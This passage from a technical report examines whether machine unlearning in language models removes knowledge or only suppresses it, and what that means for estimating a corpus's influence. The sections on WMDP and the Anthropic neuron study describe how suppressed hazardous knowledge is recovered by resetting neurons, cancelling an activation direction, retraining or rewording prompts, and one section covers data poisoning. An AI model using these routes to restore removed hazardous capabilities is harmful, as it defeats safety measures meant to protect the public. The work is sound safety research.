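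The 40 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary text. Models mostly recite passages that occur many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran a similar test on another model, found that licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the recited passages. Facts can survive more easily than exact wording, because a paraphrase preserves the fact in different words.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, traced how far songs and books spread through training data. In one collection used late in the training of an open model, exact matches of at least five words covered 94.2 per cent of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The matches came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics appeared in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a Stack Overflow answer that used them as filler text. Matches of at least seven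 words also covered about 20 per cent of a song released after the collection was compiled, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

These matches show where copies exist, but not which copies a model learned from. They do show that source names are a poor guide to where content appears. Removing lyrics websites would leave many of the lyrics in the corpus, and removing GitHub would remove some lyrics along with the code.

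### How the choice of forget set changes the result

Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test ways of choosing a forget set. For each of six models, they selected up to 50 songs and books that the model could partly recite and tried to stop it from reciting them. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact 100 characters that followed.

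Three of the forget sets came from searching training data for text that matched the requested works, either by keywords or by exact strings. Unlearning these sets with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, reduced the number of extractable passages in the requested works by only about 21 per cent on average, and by 23 to 26 per cent in songs and books that nobody had asked to remove. A fourth, "evaluation-aware" set consisted of the passages used in the test. Unlearning it removed 99.4 per cent of the extractable passages in the requested works, but also 86.3 per cent of those in the others. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 5.5 percentage points, and by 10.4 points for the worst-affected model.

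The weak results from text matching are partly due to the unlearning method. On three of the models, unlearning the forget sets from one keyword search removed 10.5 per cent of the requested passages with SimNPO, 32.8 per cent with RMU and 98.2 per cent with UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions. UNDIAL also removed 83.5 per cent of the extractable passages in the other works. The forget sets differed in size, so some led to more updates than others. CleanSlate therefore does not isolate the effect of choosing better text, but none of the combinations tested removed the requested works without substantial losses elsewhere.

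CleanSlate doesn't include models trained without the works, and it measures recitation, which is narrower than influence. But a model trained without 50 particular works should still be able to recite most of the others, so losses this widespread are very unlikely to match the effect of leaving those 50 out.

The choice of forget set can change the sign of an estimate. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compares four ways of writing forget text about chosen targets. All four runs used gradient ascent on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The table gives scores out of 100, including on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

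| Forget set | Questions about the targets | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.8 | 40.6 |
| RWKU | 59.6 | 36.8 |
| ELUDe | 57.0 | 32.3 |
| DirectQA | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGE | 53.7 | 29.6 |

The TriviaQA score rises by nearly 6 points with DirectQA and falls by 11 with MAGE. A researcher who read these changes as the influence of what the model had learned about the targets would conclude from the DirectQA result that this learning had harmed the model's general knowledge and from the MAGE result that it had helped, even though the original model's training data are the same in both cases.

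Some forget sets also include material that the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) treats this as a separate source of interference with retained text. Other forget sets leave out facts from which the model could work out the target. These facts are part of what this report calls the target's forget-closure. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), adding such facts improved forgetting more than adding the same number of surface examples, but it also harmed some nearby knowledge.

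### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Facts that appear often in training data are harder to remove. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) showed this on OLMo-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The study required access to the model's training corpus, Dolma. Researchers cannot do this kind of analysis for most large language models because their training data are unknown (Ai2, *Machine unlearning with Olmo*, 2025).

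Krishnan and colleagues collected pairs of names, such as a country and its capital or a book and its author. They counted how often the two names in each pair occurred within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, and divided the pairs into low-, medium- and high-count groups. The median count in the high group was at least 100 times that in the low group. They unlearned 100 facts from either the high or the low group, using the medium group as the retain set.

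For a similar loss of general performance, the model forgot low-count facts more thoroughly than high-count ones. In some runs it also stopped answering reworded questions about high-count facts, but its performance on a true-or-false test never fell below 99 per cent.

Krishnan and colleagues found similar results in a controlled experiment. They trained small models on 10,000 made-up biographies, repeating some people's biographies ten times as often as others, in varied wording. They then made the models unlearn questions about where people worked. The smallest model's score on these questions fell below 20 per cent for both groups, but it was still about 20 points better at completing the frequently repeated biographies than the others. The exception was unlearning by training the model to reply "I don't know", which left it able to complete nearly all the biographies in both groups.

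Unlearning-based ablation has difficulty measuring a source's influence because the total number of copies of a fact affects how hard it is to unlearn, while the source's influence depends on whether there are enough copies elsewhere. The table shows the four simplest cases. Its entries are expectations based on these results, since Krishnan and colleagues did not train leave-out models.

| | Fact appears only in the source | Fact also appears elsewhere |
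|---|---|---|
| **Rare fact** | Both the leave-out and unlearned models lack it | The leave-out model may know it, but the unlearned model lacks it |
| **Frequent fact** | The leave-out model lacks it, but the unlearned model may keep it | The leave-out model knows it, and the unlearned model may keep it |

The top-right case, collateral damage, makes the source look more influential than it is, and the bottom-left case, residual knowledge, makes it look less influential. Running more updates until the frequent facts disappear would reduce the residual knowledge but also remove more facts that the leave-out model should have learned. The balance between these cases probably varies by corpus. A collection of specialist papers may contain many rare facts found nowhere else, while an encyclopaedia mostly covers subjects that others have also written about.

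### Samples, style and skills

When Zhao and colleagues ranked their 48 corpora, they unlearned only 2,000 texts from each. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so fewer than one in a thousand could have been in the forget set, yet the model lost more than two fifths of its score on Natural Questions. The forget set probably included the relevant article for at most a handful of those questions, so most of the drop must have come from effects on knowledge or abilities beyond the sampled articles.

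These effects are likely to be strongest for whatever the sampled texts have in common. In a simplified model, each text's gradient is the sum of two equally large parts, one shared by every text and one individual part at right angles to all the others. One ascent step on each of 2,000 texts then moves the weights 2,000 times as far in the shared direction as in any one text's individual direction. Real gradients change during unlearning and overlap in more complicated ways, but the tendency should remain. The shared part mainly covers encyclopaedic style, page layout and common vocabulary, and the individual part covers details such as a particular date.

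A leave-out model would still learn much of that common material from other sources. Without StackExchange, for example, it could learn from other forums that an answer usually follows a question. But a source may also contribute to a general skill, such as explaining a solution step by step, that the model learns gradually from millions of examples. Unlearning a sample might then weaken the right skill, but how much it weakened would depend on how long the updates ran.

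The format of the forget set also affects the measurement. In the biography experiment, Krishnan and colleagues ran the unlearning updates on questions and answers rather than on the biographies themselves. For people outside both the forget and retain sets, question-answering performance fell by 25 per cent, while the ability to complete biographies fell by only 10 per cent, so the unlearning had damaged the model's ability to answer questions more than its underlying knowledge. A forget set of questions and answers can therefore make a corpus look more important on a question-answering benchmark than a forget set with the same facts in prose would.

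### Why zero is the wrong target

A leave-out model will not score zero on questions about a source if other text contains or suggests some of what is in that source. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 wrote questions from excerpts, and the researchers scored each answer by how closely its wording matched the reference answer. The full model scored 59.4 out of 100, and the model retrained without the books scored 28.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22.1 to 35.7. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.40 and 29.15 for the same comparison.

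These figures put the books' influence at about 30 points. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term both reduced the score to zero. Someone who treated those unlearned models as leave-out models would estimate the influence at 59.4 points, nearly twice the correct figure.

However, the "retrained" model was only fine-tuned, not pretrained again. Lee and colleagues started from ICLM-7B, an existing model whose pretraining data, they say, did not contain the books. (Ling and colleagues describe the models as Llama-2-7B.) They fine-tuned it on the books and a Harry Potter fan wiki to produce the full model, and on the wiki alone to produce the retrained model. The comparison therefore measures what the books added during fine-tuning, not what they would have added as part of a pretraining corpus.

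The 28.9 points also don't all reflect knowledge of Harry Potter, because a wrong answer can earn points by sharing words with the right one. The wiki and any discussion of the books in the pretraining data could have supplied some of the other answers. *MUSE* includes a similar test on BBC news articles published after the release of its starting model, Llama-2-7B. The full model scored 63.9, and the model fine-tuned without the articles to be unlearned still scored 33.1. It could have learned something from the other articles, but guesses and partial matches probably account for some of its score. Whatever their origin, points that a model scores without the removed text are not part of that text's influence.

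## Knowledge that survives unlearning

A leave-out model cannot answer questions that only the source corpus could have taught it to answer. An unlearned model may fail the same questions even though it still contains the information, because the unlearning updates keep that information from reaching its output. The two models can then score the same on one test and behave very differently on the next. If the hidden information still supports other abilities, a researcher who uses the unlearned model to estimate influence will not attribute those abilities to the corpus.

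### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which general knowledge does not settle. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 and the training data had said so. If an unlearning method removes the information, the weights it produces should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

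I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, but a successful guess sets a minimum. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and some procedure reads the right one out of the weights with probability p, the weights hold at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about it. At p = 0.9 that is about 0.53 bits. At p = 0.5 it is zero, but a minimum of zero leaves open that a better procedure would find something. Tests can therefore prove that information survived, but a failed test cannot prove that it is gone.

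Removal in this sense is more than ablation requires, since a model trained without the source corpus would still learn whatever other text supplies. But a method that only suppresses facts presumably also fails to remove those found only in the source corpus, and the estimate of the corpus's influence depends on those facts.

The table shows what to expect from four measurements when nobody could guess the answers from other knowledge.

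| Measurement | Information removed | Information suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Near chance | Can also be near chance |
| Probability given to each answer's text | The right answer ranks first about as often as chance | The right answer may still rank first on most questions |
| Internal activations | No layer favours the right answer | The right answer may appear in middle layers and then fade |
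| Accuracy after retraining on other removed facts | Stays near chance | Rises towards its former level |

Developers of unlearning methods often judge them by benchmark accuracy. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) applies a new method to Meta's Llama 3 70B and reports that accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark of hazardous knowledge, fell from 53.0 to 27.6 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and the paper concludes that the method nearly reaches the forgetting target. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.2 points. Successful removal would produce these scores, but so would well-targeted suppression of knowledge that remains in the model.

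Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay almost the same while other outputs change. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning cut the rate at which a four-billion-parameter model complied with hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4 per cent, but its accuracy on the same WMDP questions fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent. According to the paper, this is because the method mainly taught the model to refuse. If these changes measured the influence of the forget set, that text would have contributed almost everything to the model's compliance and almost nothing to its accuracy.

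Examining the model's internal activations can help tell the cases apart. The logit lens takes the activations at a middle layer and translates them into predicted words as if they came from the last layer. This assumes the two layers represent words in the same way. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) instead uses a Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a change at the middle layer affects a later one. The paper then checks how highly the supposedly forgotten name or answer ranks at each layer. A high rank would show that the association is still accessible even though the model has learned not to express it.

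Failing to find the answer with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, is weaker evidence than finding it. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, although other researchers have extracted the information from such models. A probe can only find what the model computes on the text it is given, and the weights may hold more.

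### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied several of these measurements to publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning on cybersecurity text. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

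According to a press report, Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), researchers tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions of WMDP. On the standard test, accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

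"Most" has to be compared with two baselines. A model never trained on the material would rank the correct answer first on about a quarter of four-option questions by chance, and on more if the wrong answers are worded less plausibly. A model that had forgotten nothing might score below 100 per cent, because some of the original model's correct answers were lucky. If a model scores 53 per cent on four-option questions, and either knows an answer or guesses evenly, about 30 per cent of its correct answers are guesses. More than half is therefore well above the score expected from complete ignorance and could be close to full retention. The count does not show how strongly a model still favours the right answer, since an answer ranks first whether it is slightly or a thousand times more probable than the next.

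Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons before and after the unlearning to see how it had lowered the scores. In their description, each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the running total that the model's layers pass along. They found two patterns.

The methods that do best on the standard test **disturbed the model's computation**. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity but still responded weakly to other text. As an invented example, suppose the running total of the earlier layers' outputs has a length of 10, and one of these neurons normally adds a vector of length 0.1. At 100 times its usual activity, the neuron adds a vector of length 10, as long as the running total itself. This disrupts the model's computation of the answer, but only on cybersecurity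 text. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input.

**Late suppression** occurred with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to withstand later retraining. These models appear to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that the neurons responsible for the suppression were already active on all kinds of text, and that unlearning made them 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times with TAR. Infobae adds that the harm extended to text on other subjects.

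Shone and Dunlap tested these explanations by undoing part of the change. In some of the models, returning a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 to their earlier state put some of the lost answers back in first place. Returning randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This could mean that the altered neurons had been blocking the answers, or that their earlier settings contained the answers. Blocking seems more likely, because a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many separate questions. 凤凰网 reports that in the companion study, deleting a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

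Another experiment avoided the problem by restoring nothing from the original model. Unlearning with K-FADE or CUT (Li and colleagues' name for an early version of RMU) had shifted the model's internal signals on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent, according to 凤凰网. A single direction shared by all the questions cannot contain a different answer to each, so the answers must have come from what was left in the model.

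This result also suggests that 14 is an undercount. If the researchers calculated these shares over the questions that the original model had answered correctly, the K-FADE and CUT models fell below half before the correction and would not be among the 14, even though they had kept much of their original knowledge.

The study has no leave-out models, so it cannot show how much of the surviving information is residual knowledge and how much the models could have learned from text outside the forget set. According to Infobae, the researchers think a technique that really deleted the information might do badly on current tests. That would make sense if many of the test questions concern facts that are not in the forget set. A method would have to block the whole subject to score near chance on those questions, which would put the model's score below that of a leave-out model. The business magazine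 Inc. Russia notes that the study also does not prove that complete removal is impossible, because its results apply to particular models and methods.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Two years earlier, Deeb and Roger had reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. Researchers had already measured how quickly an unlearned model relearns the forgotten material, assuming that fast relearning means the information was never removed. But this test lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model that really lacked the facts would learn them. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) cites evidence that a model can relearn a deleted concept quickly by adapting neurons with similar meanings.

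Deeb and Roger tested whether forgotten facts remain in a model's weights by dividing the facts into two groups. They retrained the unlearned model on one group and tested it only on the other. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess the others. Learning the year of one historical event, for example, reveals practically nothing about the year of another. If accuracy on the second group rises, the retraining must have made information already in the weights available, because it cannot have taught the model those answers.

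Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. They compiled three sets of questions on material the model learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. For a fourth set, they taught the model randomly generated birthdays for made-up people. They unlearned the facts in plain prose but tested them with multiple-choice questions, so that a model that had only forgotten a format would not appear to have forgotten the facts. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on incorrect answers. The main results use only models that lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep.

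RMU and gradient ascent both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. For the facts from pretraining, retraining then brought accuracy on the untouched group back close to its original level with all three methods. Deeb and Roger express this as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

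The rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. Dividing by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining is a useful precaution, because training on the question format could improve any model's accuracy.

Accuracy includes lucky guesses, so the 88 per cent recovery rate does not mean that 88 per cent of the knowledge survived. Suppose that after retraining the original model scores 60 per cent and the unlearned model 52.8 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent. If guessing gives 25 per cent, the unlearned model is 27.8 points above chance, about 79 per cent of the original's 35. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42 per cent. In this example, most of the knowledge survived on either calculation.

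*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* treats the experiment as definitive proof that the facts had not been removed. That is fair as long as the facts are independent, which is most certain for the random birthdays and least certain for the MMLU subjects. But the experiment does not measure what any one source of text contributed, since many sources give the year of a famous event.

Deeb and Roger also compared facts from pretraining with the birthdays they had added by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that tests on added facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is on facts from pretraining. Many experiments that compare an unlearned model with a retrained one also add facts by fine-tuning, because this makes retraining practical. These experiments may therefore understate how much knowledge remains when someone unlearns part of a pretraining corpus.

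The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers an explanation for such recoveries. Most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, so the structure that supports an ability stays in place. When training resumes, reconnecting that structure to the output takes a smaller change than building a new one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites 2024 work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a controlled study, also found that information that seemed gone on standard tests could reappear when the researchers changed the questions.

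This is a problem for GRACE, Zhao and colleagues' method for ranking corpora. Its rounds of ordinary training may restore some of the knowledge that gradient ascent has just suppressed, and the amount may differ between corpora. The final perplexity on the target corpus would not measure how much of that knowledge the model can still use elsewhere.

### Influence that does not involve recall

Besides teaching a model facts it can state, a corpus can change how the model treats inputs outside the corpus, and for many benchmarks this matters more. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes such effects in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Data poisoning means planting altered examples in the training data to change a model's behaviour, for instance so that it misclassifies one particular input that is not in the training data. Because the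 researchers know which examples they planted, they can give the unlearning method the exact forget set. They also know that a model retrained without those examples would not show the effect, so they can check whether unlearning achieves the same result.

One test can detect the influence of training data even when it causes no change in behaviour that a user would notice. Researchers add random noise to some of the training images and keep a record of it. In a model trained on these images, the way the loss responds to small changes in the original images correlates weakly with the recorded noise. For a model that never saw the noisy images, the correlation should be zero on average. If the correlation remains after unlearning, those images still influence the model, whatever its accuracy.

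Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the unlearning methods they tested failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large compute budget. Planted examples are unusual because most are designed to have a strong effect, so the result does not show how much of Wikipedia's or GitHub's influence would survive. However, the methods had the advantage of a complete list of the examples responsible, which is not available in unlearning-based ablation when someone unlearns only a small sample of a corpus.

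### What an unchanged score means

If a researcher unlearns a corpus and a benchmark score does not change, the corpus may have been unimportant for that benchmark, or it may have contributed knowledge that the model still has and uses. If unlearning caused no collateral damage, the corpus's true influence equals the number of points that the remaining knowledge adds to the score. That could be 0 or 10, and the researcher cannot tell which from the score.

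When unlearning works by disrupting a model's computation on text like the corpus, knowledge from that corpus is likely to survive on benchmarks that look different from it. For example, training on computer code might teach a model to track quantities through a series of steps, which also helps it solve word problems in ordinary prose. If unlearning then creates neurons that fire strongly on code and disrupt the computation that follows, the model's score on a coding test collapses. Those neurons stay inactive on the word problems, so the model works much as before and still uses the skill it learned from code. A researcher would conclude that code does not help with word problems, even though a model trained without code would have done worse on them.

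Late suppression can have the same result, because an answer that the model computes in its middle layers and suppresses near the output may still be available for other purposes. If a physics question requires a mathematical fact as an intermediate step, the model might use the fact without stating it. This is a conjecture about benchmarks, since Shone and Dunlap tested direct questions about cybersecurity, but it is relevant to GRACE, which uses gradient ascent.

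An unchanged benchmark score after unlearning is weaker evidence that a corpus does not matter if the score would often stay unchanged even when the corpus does matter. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a corpus is equally likely to matter or not matter for a benchmark. If it does not matter, the score stays unchanged 95 per cent of the time. If it does matter, the score stays unchanged only 5 per cent of the time with a method that reliably removes the corpus's contribution, but 60 per cent of the time with a method that mostly suppresses it. After seeing an unchanged score, the researcher should lower the probability that the corpus matters from 50 to 5 per cent if they used the reliable method, but only to about 39 per cent if they used the other.

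Zhao and colleagues advise against using too much Wikipedia for advanced mathematics because a score hardly changed after the model unlearned Wikipedia. This assumes that the model had stopped using what it learned from Wikipedia, which the experiment did not test. The assumption is especially doubtful for an encyclopaedia, because facts that appear often in training data are harder to unlearn.

### When suppression is enough

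A developer can reasonably reply that only the output matters. If a company has to stop its model from reciting a song or explaining an attack, and the model no longer does so, users are no worse off if the information remains in the weights. 凤凰网 grants that blocking dangerous answers has value of its own. *Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI, accepts a narrower version of the argument. It describes suppression after training as even plausibly effective only when people use a model through an interface that the developer monitors, whereas anyone who can download the weights can retrain them.

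Retained knowledge does not seem to matter in itself when ablation is used to measure influence, since influence is a difference between two scores and a score depends only on outputs. If an unlearned model gets the same benchmark score as a model trained without the corpus, the estimate for that benchmark is correct, even if the unlearned model retains the knowledge. But suppressing knowledge gives no reason to expect the scores to match. The score of a model trained without the corpus depends on what the remaining data can teach, whereas a suppressed model's score depends on how strongly the updates block an answer and which inputs trigger the block. The developer can adjust both without changing the data.

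## Damage to abilities the corpus did not supply

Some of what an unlearned model loses outside the corpus's subject is collateral damage, and some reflects the corpus's real influence, because a model trained without the corpus would lack it too. Benchmark scores combine both losses, so they can't be used alone to tell how much of a drop is damage.

### Losses a leave-out model would share

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained models from scratch without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, while the models kept their beneficial abilities. Removing other corpora may damage beneficial abilities too. Anthropic warns that some abilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including data filtering,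 could separate them cleanly. If an ablation causes this wider loss, the estimate of the corpus's influence should include it.

The Harry Potter test in *MUSE* includes a retrained model, though one retrained only by fine-tuning, so it can separate the loss of what the corpus taught from damage to other abilities. Each unlearning method had to remove knowledge of the books and keep knowledge of the fan wiki, and *MUSE* reports scores on questions about each.

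| Model | Books | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 29.2 | 69.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO with a retain term | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| RMU | 47.8 | 64.9 |

The model retrained without the books did no worse on the wiki questions. NPO came within about 4 points of the retrained model on the books but lost 22 points on the wiki. Without the retrained model for comparison, a researcher would attribute those 22 points to the books. That conclusion would seem plausible because the books and the wiki tell the same story.

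### How the updates reach other abilities

Damage spreads from one ability to another because they share weights. According to Inc. Russia, Shone and Dunlap say unlearning is difficult partly because a fact usually involves many neurons that also process other information.

A single step of gradient ascent shows the effect. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on a forget-set text and g_B the gradient on some other text. A small ascent step of size η moves the weights by η × g_A, which changes the loss on the other text by about

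η × (g_A · g_B).

When two texts pull the weights in similar directions, the dot product of their loss gradients is positive, and a gradient ascent step on one makes the model worse at both. In ordinary training, the same overlap means that a descent step on one text also lowers the loss on the other. Real influence and collateral damage therefore pass through the same shared weights. However, a model trained without the corpus still learns much of the shared ability from other text, while gradient ascent weakens that ability without replacing it.

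The damage can grow very large because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, even when the objective includes a retain term. If the objective weights the forget and retain losses equally, any change that raises the forget loss by more than the retain loss improves the objective. Cutting the probability of a forget-set token from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ raises its loss by 23 nats, even though the model would almost never have produced the token before the cut.

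Ling and colleagues tested the original and unlearned models on 500 harmless questions. The average log-likelihood of the correct answer was −3.5 for the original model, −436 after gradient ascent and −673 after gradient ascent with a retain term. When asked to write answers, both unlearned models produced only empty, extremely short or highly repetitive text.

After ascent with a retain term, the model still scored 50.8 on MMLU, down from 58.1. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three. On TruthfulQA, which Ling and colleagues used to score the truthfulness of open-ended answers, the same method reduced the score from 34.8 to zero. Expressed as relative losses, as in GRACE, these changes make it appear that the unlearned text supplied 13 per cent of the model's ability on MMLU and all of its ability on TruthfulQA. Much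 of that gap comes from the answer format. Isonuma and Titov also tested how answer format affects unlearning-based estimates.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, offer another explanation for such collapses, which is that the unlearning loss penalises every token of the forget text, including common words such as "get" and "on". They removed each token of a question in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the model's answer fell. In collapsed models, no token mattered, and the output was nonsense whatever the question.

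This is plausible, but a model that ignores its whole prompt has collapsed by definition, so the measurement is weak evidence about the cause. A more direct test would be to penalise only the tokens that carry the target knowledge and check whether the model still collapses. Selecting those tokens would be hard for a whole corpus, because common words and turns of phrase are part of what a model learns from it.

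### Harmless questions near the forgotten subject

Tests of collateral damage usually ask plain questions about other subjects. Ling and colleagues kept the questions harmless but moved their context closer to the forgotten subject, in three ways:

- They replaced one of the wrong options in an MMLU question with a term from the forgotten subject, such as the name of a virus.
- They put a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, and scored only the MMLU answer.
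- They put the label "biosecurity risk" above an unrelated question, for example one about accounting.

Ling and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity text from two models, running each method ten times. These are the average scores for Zephyr-7B-β. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. RA² is their own method, which moves the activations on forget-set text towards nearby activations from retain-set text.

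| Method | WMDP biology | Plain MMLU | Changed option | WMDP question first | Biosecurity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.8 |
| Ascent with a retain term | 27.6 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

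RMU lowers the model's score by less than 2 points on plain MMLU but by 26 points when a WMDP question comes first. RMU-LAT has the best plain score of the unlearned models but the worst score after a WMDP question. In one example, the RMU model could name the pigment that makes plants green but produced gibberish when a note above the question mentioned a biosecurity review. RA² does better but still loses nearly 14 points after a WMDP question. RMU does much more damage to plain MMLU on the other model, Qwen3-8B, where it lowers the score from 72.9 to 57.3.

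A leave-out model should not fail an accounting question because of the label above it. Ling and colleagues looked for evidence of this in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* models, one of which had no dual-use biology text in its pretraining data. They plotted the answer probabilities of the filtered, unfiltered, and unlearned models on 3,000 questions that each followed a WMDP question. Of the unlearning methods, RA² came closest to the filtered and unfiltered models. The plot uses t-SNE, a two-dimensional projection that does not reliably preserve distances, so it does not measure how much damage remains.

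Ordinary benchmarks also contain such mixed contexts. A reading test may include a table or a formula, and a question in prose may quote some code. If a researcher unlearns a code corpus by disrupting the model's response to code, the model may do worse on these items even when they require no knowledge of code. The estimate of the corpus's influence will then tend to be too high for benchmarks that resemble the forget set. It will tend to be too low for other benchmarks, because the suppressed knowledge can still help the model there.

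### Recoverable or destructive forgetting

Weaker unlearning updates do less damage but leave more knowledge in the model. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off for six methods. Four combined gradient ascent or NPO with one of two kinds of retain term. The other two were RMU and a method that trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change in weights. The researchers used three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and text from BBC news, the Harry Potter books and WMDP.

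The recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten answers that the model gave again when only the prompt was changed. Across the six methods, it averaged 51 per cent for the news articles, 31 per cent for the books and 54 per cent for WMDP. Some of these recoveries may be luck, since the test tried several prompts per question. On WMDP's four-option questions, three independent guesses would include the right answer 58 per cent of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the news articles and books, where the model had to write the answer itself.

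Their destructive rate is the share of irrelevant or nonsensical answers. They trained slightly longer than usually recommended and calculated the recovery and destructive rates at five points during training. NPO with one of the retain terms went from a high recovery rate to a high destructive rate as training continued. RMU caused less destruction, but its recovery rate hardly improved. No method achieved a low rate on both measures.

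Zhang and colleagues want both rates at zero, but a leave-out model would still give some of the correct answers, and the two rates do not show how many. As the updates continue, the model loses more knowledge and its other abilities suffer more damage, so the estimated influence keeps rising. The estimate may be correct at some point, but a researcher without a leave-out model cannot tell when.

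### Why a retain set is not a neutral repair

A retain set limits damage, but it also gives the model extra training on other text. GRACE can take more rounds of retraining for one corpus than for another, so the amount of extra training varies. This training may improve some abilities, which would hide a loss of ability or make the unlearned corpus look harmful.

The retain text also changes with the corpus, because Zhao and colleagues exclude whichever corpus they are unlearning. Retraining can still include Python and C from GitHub when the target is HTML, but it includes none of GitHub's code when the target is all of GitHub. A model trained without GitHub would also be worse at coding, so part of the resulting loss reflects GitHub's real influence. But retraining also repairs less of the damage to coding abilities that other sources could have taught, which moves broad corpora up the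 ranking.

Ling and colleagues use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set in their WMDP experiments. That makes sense for removing hazardous knowledge, but anyone who used the same retain set to estimate Wikipedia's influence would be preserving that influence while trying to remove it.

The abilities a retain set protects also depend on which examples are sampled. Ling and colleagues ran RA² with 500 WikiText examples and with smaller subsets, keeping the total number of presentations the same. MMLU scores varied between 52.9 and 56.6, with no consistent trend by sample size. The lowest score came from 250 examples, while 25 examples gave 56.0. Scores after a WMDP question ranged from 41.8 to 52.0. Across the ten main runs of RA², the standard deviation on MMLU was only 0.06 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the spread. The choice of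 retain text can evidently change a score by more than many corpora contribute to it.

Questions asked alone are also easier to protect than questions that follow one on the forgotten subject. After RA² without its retain term, the model scored 26.8 on MMLU. A weak retain term raised the score to 55.3, almost as high as with the full-strength term, but the model still scored only 29.3 when the MMLU question followed a WMDP question. Testing on plain MMLU alone would have made the repair look nearly complete.

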